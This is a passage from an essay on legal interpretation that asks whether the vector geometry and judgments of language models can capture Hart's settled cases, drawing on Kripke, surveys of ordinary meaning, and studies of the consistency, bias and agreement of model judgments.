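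The researcher would then record the model's vector at the final full stop of each story, as Lepori and colleagues did with their improbable events. The reason for the rule has to come before that point, since most language models compute each vector only from the preceding text. A control version would replace the reason with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one giving the date of the bylaw. Without this control, the researcher could mistake an effect of wording for an effect of purpose.

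She could use other rules, such as the bans on dogs and shoes, to find out which movements concern purpose. Guide dogs and unruly dogs both violate the text of the dog ban, but only unruly dogs violate its purpose, so subtracting the average vector of the guide-dog cases from that of the unruly-dog cases gives a direction that reflects a violation of purpose. If this direction is general, the four truck stories should line up along it in the order of the final column, even though none of them was used to define it.

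For the use test, the researcher would also take the story in which someone drives the truck through a park meant to be quiet, and push the story's vector against the purpose direction. If the model uses that direction as expected, it should become less likely to classify the drive as a violation of the rule, but should still classify the truck as a vehicle. Pushes of the same length in random directions should not have this selective effect.

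### One score or two

Whatever such an experiment found, an analyst looking for Hart's core would face a dilemma. A geometry that leaves out purpose groups the memorial truck with the ordinary car, while one that includes purpose can separate them but no longer shows what the words literally cover.

An invented example makes the second difficulty clearer. Let T be the degree to which a rule's words cover a case and P the degree to which the case defeats the aim of a quiet, safe park, each from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier finds a violation whenever 3T + 2P − 2.5 is positive:

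| Case | T | P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| car driven through the park | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| memorial truck | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| bicycle | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| loudspeaker on a table | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| sandwich | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |

The memorial truck is as clear as the car on T alone, but as doubtful as the bicycle on the combined score, where both get 0.5. People doubt whether the bicycle is a vehicle, whereas they doubt whether the truck's being a vehicle should matter. A judge would need different arguments for the two cases, but she couldn't distinguish them by their combined score.

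A defender of Hart can accept the first half of the dilemma. A measure of T misplaces nothing if it is meant to measure only what the words cover, just as The Volokh Conspiracy's treatment of the ambulance separates the meaning of the sign from the gatekeeper's duty. In a legal system that requires judges to follow the words, T might be most of what they need. But T itself depends on context, which weakens this reply. The meaning of "vehicle" shifted in Tobia's sentence about the broken leg, and Hart conceded in 1983 that a rule's purpose can change what a word means in that rule. So even measuring T may require some idea of purpose.

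The natural answer to the second half is to report T and P separately, much as Mukhoti and colleagues did with density and entropy. The truck at (1, 0) and the bicycle at (0.5, 0.75) are then far apart. This works only if a model represents T and P separately enough for someone to measure one without the other. In most of the models that Nunes and colleagues tested, the effect of violating the text depended on whether the person had also violated the purpose. That could mean that text and purpose are entangled, as Fuller would expect, or it could be a side effect of the scale, because a case that already gets a 6 for violating the text can rise by only one point.

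P also requires somebody to state the purpose. The experiments state it in a sentence, but a real park sign seldom does. The truck's P would be 0 if the town wanted quiet and safety, as the patriots would say, and 1 if it wanted an uncluttered park, as their opponents would say. Whoever chooses between these purposes makes much of the decision that Hart thought a person must take responsibility for, before the model computes anything.

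## Agreement: whose settled cases the geometry records

The patriots and their opponents disagree about whether the memorial truck counts as a vehicle, but nobody disputes that an ordinary car does. Hart calls this "general agreement in judgments". A case belongs to the core because competent users of the language would all apply the word to it, or would all refuse to. A model learns its vectors from people's writing, so they may reflect some of this agreement, but also the habits of whoever writes most.

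### Kripke's problem

Hart's phrase echoes Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that people can communicate only if they agree in judgments as well as in definitions. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke drew a sceptical problem from Wittgenstein's work. Suppose a man who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" he has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If so, he should have answered 5. All his past sums fit both operations, so they cannot show which one he meant.

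"Vehicle" raises the same problem. If nobody has ever brought a purple three-wheeled car to a park, every past use of the word fits both its ordinary meaning and a strange one that covers all vehicles except purple three-wheeled cars.

The problem also applies to a neural network, even though its weights determine what it would answer about the purple car. Kripke considered the view that a person means addition if he is disposed to give sums. He objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes, so what someone would answer does not establish what he should answer. A network might exclude the purple car because most of the purple things in its training data were toys. The car would then lie on the "no" side of the boundary, and nothing about its position would show that this was a mistake.

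Kripke's own solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, depends on agreement between people. A child counts as having learned addition once her answers agree often enough with those of the people around her, who correct her when she differs. No further fact has to fix the rule. A park keeper who admits purple cars is wrong because other people would correct him. People would not agree on how to correct his decision about a bicycle, so that decision cannot yet be wrong. Kripke's solution thus divides settled cases from unsettled ones in much the same place as Hart does.

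Critics object that a whole community can agree on an error. This is serious for arithmetic, where most people think 68 + 57 would be 125 whatever anybody said. It matters less for a park rule, because Hart only had to explain how people can follow the rule without making a new decision each time.

If Kripke and Hart are right, the arrangement of points in a model can only be evidence of how people would judge a case, and cannot make the case settled.

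### A point for each person

A model trained on many people's writing usually gives a sentence one vector, however much readers would disagree about it. A bicycle may end up midway between the clear cases either because half of them firmly call it a vehicle and half firmly deny it, or because everyone is unsure. An analyst needs separate information about each person to tell these situations apart.

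Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, obtained this by asking 125 people to define various concepts in their own words. They turned each definition into a sentence embedding and compared the participants in pairs. For each concept they calculated two quantities:

- *Sharedness* is the expected distance between the definitions of two people chosen at random. Despite the name, a low value means that people's definitions are alike.
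- *Idiosyncrasy* is the share of the variation in these distances that comes from particular people. It is high if, say, three people out of four write nearly the same definition and the fourth writes something unlike any of them.

The positions of a person's definitions also correctly predicted which things that person would include under a concept 63.0% of the time. Chance was 50%, and the ceiling, which depended on how consistent people's answers were, was 89.3%, so the predictions got about a third of the way from chance to the ceiling. The definitions therefore contain some information about individual differences, but far too little for an analyst to infer from someone's definition how she would judge a particular case.

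The law also needs people to agree about cases more than about definitions. One person might define a vehicle as a machine with an engine and another as something driven on roads, yet both would stop a car at the gate. Two people who wrote "a machine for carrying people" might still disagree about a bicycle. A concept can therefore have a large core even when people's definitions of it differ widely.

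### Surveys of ordinary meaning

Tobia's *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020) measured agreement directly, by asking people, and is the source of the vehicle survey that Choi compared with his cosine scores. About 2,800 people took part. Some simply judged whether each thing was a vehicle, while others judged from a dictionary definition or from data about how people commonly use the word. Neither source reliably led to the answers that people gave unaided. People using the definition tended to count too many things as vehicles, while those using the usage data tended to favour typical examples, which would exclude a case like the hearse.

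In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Martínez (2025) drew his questions from 180 real disputes. In each, a judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text and had relied on one interpretive tool, such as a dictionary or a traditional maxim about language, over a competing one. Participants had to say, for instance, whether a law against letting "any horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" run at large covered a turkey. The 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers each answered eight questions, so about 105 lawyers and 200 non-lawyers judged each dispute.

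On average, 74.7% of non-lawyers and 77.3% of lawyers chose the more popular answer. With only two answers, the minimum was 50%, so the average dispute was about halfway between an even split and unanimity. The two groups favoured the same answer in 146 of the 180 disputes. Martínez uses these results to place such disputes on a spectrum between Hart's core and penumbra. One of the pairs of limits tried earlier on Hampton's typicality curve counts a case as doubtful when between 20% and 80% of people say yes. By that standard, the average dispute was doubtful, even though a judge had called its meaning plain.

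Unlike a single judge hesitating over the bicycle, few of the participants felt this doubt. Non-lawyers were on average 86.5% confident in their answers and lawyers 89.4%, and even people in the minority were usually highly confident. A judge's certainty is therefore poor evidence that others agree with her. Durstewitz and Buehler cite research in which people strongly tended to assume that others shared their understanding of a concept.

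The experiment also used Hart's rule as an attention check. Participants read that no vehicles were allowed in the park and had to say whether large vehicles were allowed. Martínez excluded anyone who did not answer "no" with at least 90% certainty. This is sensible, but it treats people who reject a core case as inattentive rather than as disagreeing. If being competent with a word partly means getting its core cases right, then agreement among competent users is partly guaranteed. This circularity does little harm as long as few people are excluded. In this experiment, 13.8% of the non-lawyers failed either the park question or a harder one about drink-driving.

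### Putting the same question to a model

Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tried to reproduce Tobia's vehicle survey with GPT. After testing several prompts, they asked it to estimate how many participants would have called each thing a vehicle, on a seven-point scale from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all". They thought the results justified some confidence in the method. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object that Engel and McAdams already had the survey's answers and adjusted the prompt until the model reproduced them. A fairer test would use the same prompt on other words before anyone had surveyed people about them.

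Even a good prompt is of limited use if small changes to it reverse the answer. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested for such reversals with 138 invented claims based on real insurance policies. In one, a driver whose policy covers accessories in the car claims for a damaged navigation system. About 30 people had already judged each claim. The study put every claim to fifteen models in nine forms. These kept the content the same but reversed the order of "yes" and "no", added a negation, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered lettered options.

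For each model and claim, the researchers counted how many of the nine forms led to the same judgment. All nine agreed in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations. This is a severe test, since one form asks whether the reader disagrees that the person is *not* covered, which confuses people too. GPT-4 was the most consistent model, giving the same judgment in at least eight forms for 68 of the 138 claims. But one 70-billion-parameter version of Llama changed its rate of "covered" judgments by 44 percentage points when the researchers added "not" to a statement and asked whether it agreed. An insurer free to choose the wording could exploit such a model.

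Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with people, using a quantity that works much like a signed margin:

Δ = P(covered) − P(not covered),

where each P is the probability the model gives to that answer. If Δ matched human agreement perfectly, everyone would say "covered" when Δ is 1, nobody would when it is −1, and people would split evenly at 0. The best match came from GPT-4 with the plain yes-or-no question. Its Δ accounted for 60% of the variation in people's answers, and the best-fitting line was roughly

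share of people saying "covered" = 0.565 + 0.26Δ.

The line therefore predicts that a little over 80% of people would say "covered" when GPT-4 was certain that the policy covered the loss, and about 30% when it was certain that the policy did not. The sign and size of the margin carry information about legal cases, so GPT-4 partly passes the order test. But a very large margin does not identify the core, because people's responses at such margins ranged from near unanimity to substantial disagreement.

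GPT-4 failed on a case in which a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of *water* from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4's Δ was 0.85. The prompt was about how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub is one. The high Δ may therefore reflect only that the source was internal, without accounting for the fact that paint is not water.

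Most of the models in this study were small, and all are now old. Purushothama and colleagues report that Petersen and colleagues later tested GPT-5 on similar materials. With reasoning on, GPT-5's answers changed relatively little with the form of the question but still did not match people's answers well. A model can therefore give stable answers without being a good guide to agreement.

Martínez's results are more favourable to models. GPT-4 chose the answer that most non-lawyers preferred in 140 of his 180 disputes, and the judges who decided the cases did so in 139. When he asked which answer most non-lawyers would choose, GPT-4 was right in 73.7% of trials and the lawyers in 56.0%. The models could rarely name the case a question came from, and they did about equally well when they could and when they couldn't, so they were probably not just remembering the rulings. A court that wants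 to know the majority's view could reasonably treat such a model's answer as weak evidence of it.

The size of the majority is harder to get from a model. When Martínez asked one the same question repeatedly, it gave the same answer about 97% of the time. The figure stayed above 95% even at the highest temperature, a setting that makes outputs more random. The minority answer, which a quarter of people gave, rarely appeared. When he asked models to state percentages, they estimated the spread of human answers much more accurately. The models must therefore contain some information about disagreement, but the gap between their scores for "yes" and "no" is a poor measure of it. A researcher could, for example, train a probe to predict the human split from a model's internal vectors and test it on disputes about other words.

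### Twenty-six models are fewer than twenty-six witnesses

Many models together might represent a population even if one model cannot. An analyst would then treat a case as settled when all the models gave the same answer.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, provide evidence against this. They surveyed 500 people and 26 models about 25 quantities that the law might require to be reasonable, such as the number of loud events a year at a football field near a quiet neighbourhood. Half of the people gave a reasonable amount and half an ideal one. Each model gave a reasonable amount twenty times. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers but were much more alike, and on some questions the models treated a flexible standard almost as a fixed rule. A lawyer who saw only the models' answers might conclude that people agreed on a number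 when their answers in fact varied widely.

The likely reason is the models' common background. Patel and colleagues point out that many leading models learn from overlapping collections of web text and that developers build and train them in similar ways. Agreement may therefore show only that the models learned from the same source, as it may in an ensemble of classifiers trained on the same labels. Patel and colleagues also found that the models' answers were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents, and more favourable to governments and companies than people's answers were. They call these results suggestive and want further research to check them. If the results are confirmed, cases on which models agree may be settled for some groups and open for others.

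Similar errors also limit how much an analyst gains by adding models. If n models have errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two models' errors is r, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models. With n = 26 and an invented r of 0.5, this is 26/13.5, or about 1.9. However many such models the analyst added, they would never be worth more than two independent ones.

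In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, Choi found frontier models inaccurate about ordinary meaning, using questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) uses Choi's data to defend the models. On average, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the mean human answer by 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points, while a typical human respondent missed it by 21 to 23. By this measure, each model was about as good a guide to public opinion as one person picked at random. This is a fair defence against the charge that the models do worse than an individual judge, but they still can't replace a survey, because the average of 100 randomly chosen people would typically miss the mean by only about a tenth as much, or roughly 2 points. Averaging the models would help less, since *Generative Gap Filling* also finds that models agree with one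 another much more than people do.

Models sometimes disagree, and their disagreement may be more informative than their agreement. AI developers now write rules in ordinary language for their systems, and these rules have doubtful cases just as bylaws do. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He and colleagues had a panel of models judge whether responses complied with such rules in 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations with chatbots. The judgments became more consistent when the researchers rewrote ambiguous rules, as a legislature might amend a statute, and when they told the models how to interpret the rules. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave twelve leading models scenarios in which two principles conflicted, and found more than 70,000 in which the models behaved very differently. Strong disagreement tended to reveal contradictions or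 ambiguities in the written principles.

When models with such similar training disagree about a rule, the rule may well be unclear, although the wording of the question could also cause the disagreement. If the models agree, someone still has to check whether people agree too. The comparison with law is also incomplete, because a developer can rewrite an unclear rule at once, whereas a judge has to decide the case under the existing rule.

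### A ruling overnight

Suppose a court holds that the park rule covers electric scooters. Lawyers in that jurisdiction then agree that scooters must stay out, including those who think the court was wrong. Ordinary speakers may still disagree about the word "vehicle" as much as before. The case has moved from the penumbra to the core because people accept the court's authority to settle it. For Hart, this authority also depends on agreement in practice, because officials must share a standard for identifying valid law, which he called the "rule of recognition".

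A court's ruling does not change a trained model's weights, so the model computes the same vectors for the same text about scooters until someone retrains it or supplies the ruling. If a lawyer puts the ruling in the prompt, a contextual model can compute new vectors for the words that follow, and the vector for "scooter" may move well away from the boundary.

Retraining does not guarantee the right change either. Ordinary training does not automatically give a supreme court's judgment more weight than a blog post. If thousands of posts say scooters are not vehicles and a single judgment holds that they are, the posts may have more influence. When a higher court reverses a judgment, the old text may remain in the training data. Rulings also bind only in certain jurisdictions, so the same scooter can be a clear case in one state and a doubtful one in another. A single position for "scooter"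 cannot be right for both.

The two kinds of agreement can differ for a long time. The tomato has been a vegetable for tariff purposes since 1893, yet Choi still found the word "tomato" about midway between "fruit" and "vegetable". *McBoyle* placed airplanes outside the statute on stolen vehicles, and Congress then added aircraft to the statute in 1945. Neither change in legal status required people to use "airplane" or "vehicle" differently.

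An analyst therefore has to say whether the geometry should record agreement about ordinary language or agreement about the law. The tomato's middle position may be accurate for ordinary language, but it is wrong for the law, which settled the question more than 130 years ago.

### Could measurement replace the judge?

Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested during oral argument that the most useful way to settle the ordinary meaning of a statute might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. Pruss and Allen argue that neither a poll nor a model that imitates one could replace a judge, even if the imitation were accurate. They give three main reasons:

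1. Meaning depends on context, and deciding which context is relevant requires a value judgment.
2. Ordinary meaning is what a hypothetical reasonable reader would understand, so no survey of actual people can simply discover it.
3. Adding up people's opinions, including their prejudices, is not a legitimate way to decide what the law requires.

*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) illustrates the problem of context. The Supreme Court had to decide whether a 1964 ban on discrimination because of sex protected gay and transgender employees. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that it did, since an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men is firing him for something it would accept in a woman. Justice Alito replied that hardly any American surveyed in 1964 would have read the law that way. Both claimed to follow the text's ordinary meaning. A perfect survey from 1964 might have confirmed Alito's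 claim, but Gorsuch thought people's expectations at the time were irrelevant, and more data could not have settled that disagreement.

This is a strong argument against letting a measurement decide a disputed case, but a weaker one against using measurements to check what judges claim. A judge who writes that a text is plain to ordinary readers has made a claim about people, and if 45% of them read it the other way, she is probably wrong. Reasonable readers may be hypothetical, but a judge who says that nearly all actual readers are unreasonable should explain why. Martínez accepts that how far a judge should rely on plain meaning is partly a normative question, but argues that once a legal system has chosen to rely on it, evidence of how readers understand a text becomes relevant.

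His data also reduce the worry about whose opinions a judge consults. Among the non-lawyers, most Democrats and most Republicans chose the same answer in 93.9% of disputes, and most white and most non-white participants did so in 92.2%.

This reply does not solve the problem of context, because Martínez had to choose the context before anybody answered. He showed participants the provision and the facts the judge had reported as relevant to its plain meaning. If the judge had left out an important fact, lawyers, non-lawyers and models might all have agreed on an answer that the missing fact would have changed. In addition, his questions were about what a text meant, and he notes that people who agree on the meaning could still disagree about how the judge should decide.

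The objection about legitimacy is also weaker in the core than in the penumbra. A park keeper who turns a car away relies on an agreement that existed before the dispute, and the driver could have known the result in advance. But when a court polls the public about a bicycle already in the park, it asks for a new decision and applies it to a cyclist who could not have known it. If 60% said the bicycle was a vehicle, the poll would show that the rule had been unclear when the cyclist rode in.
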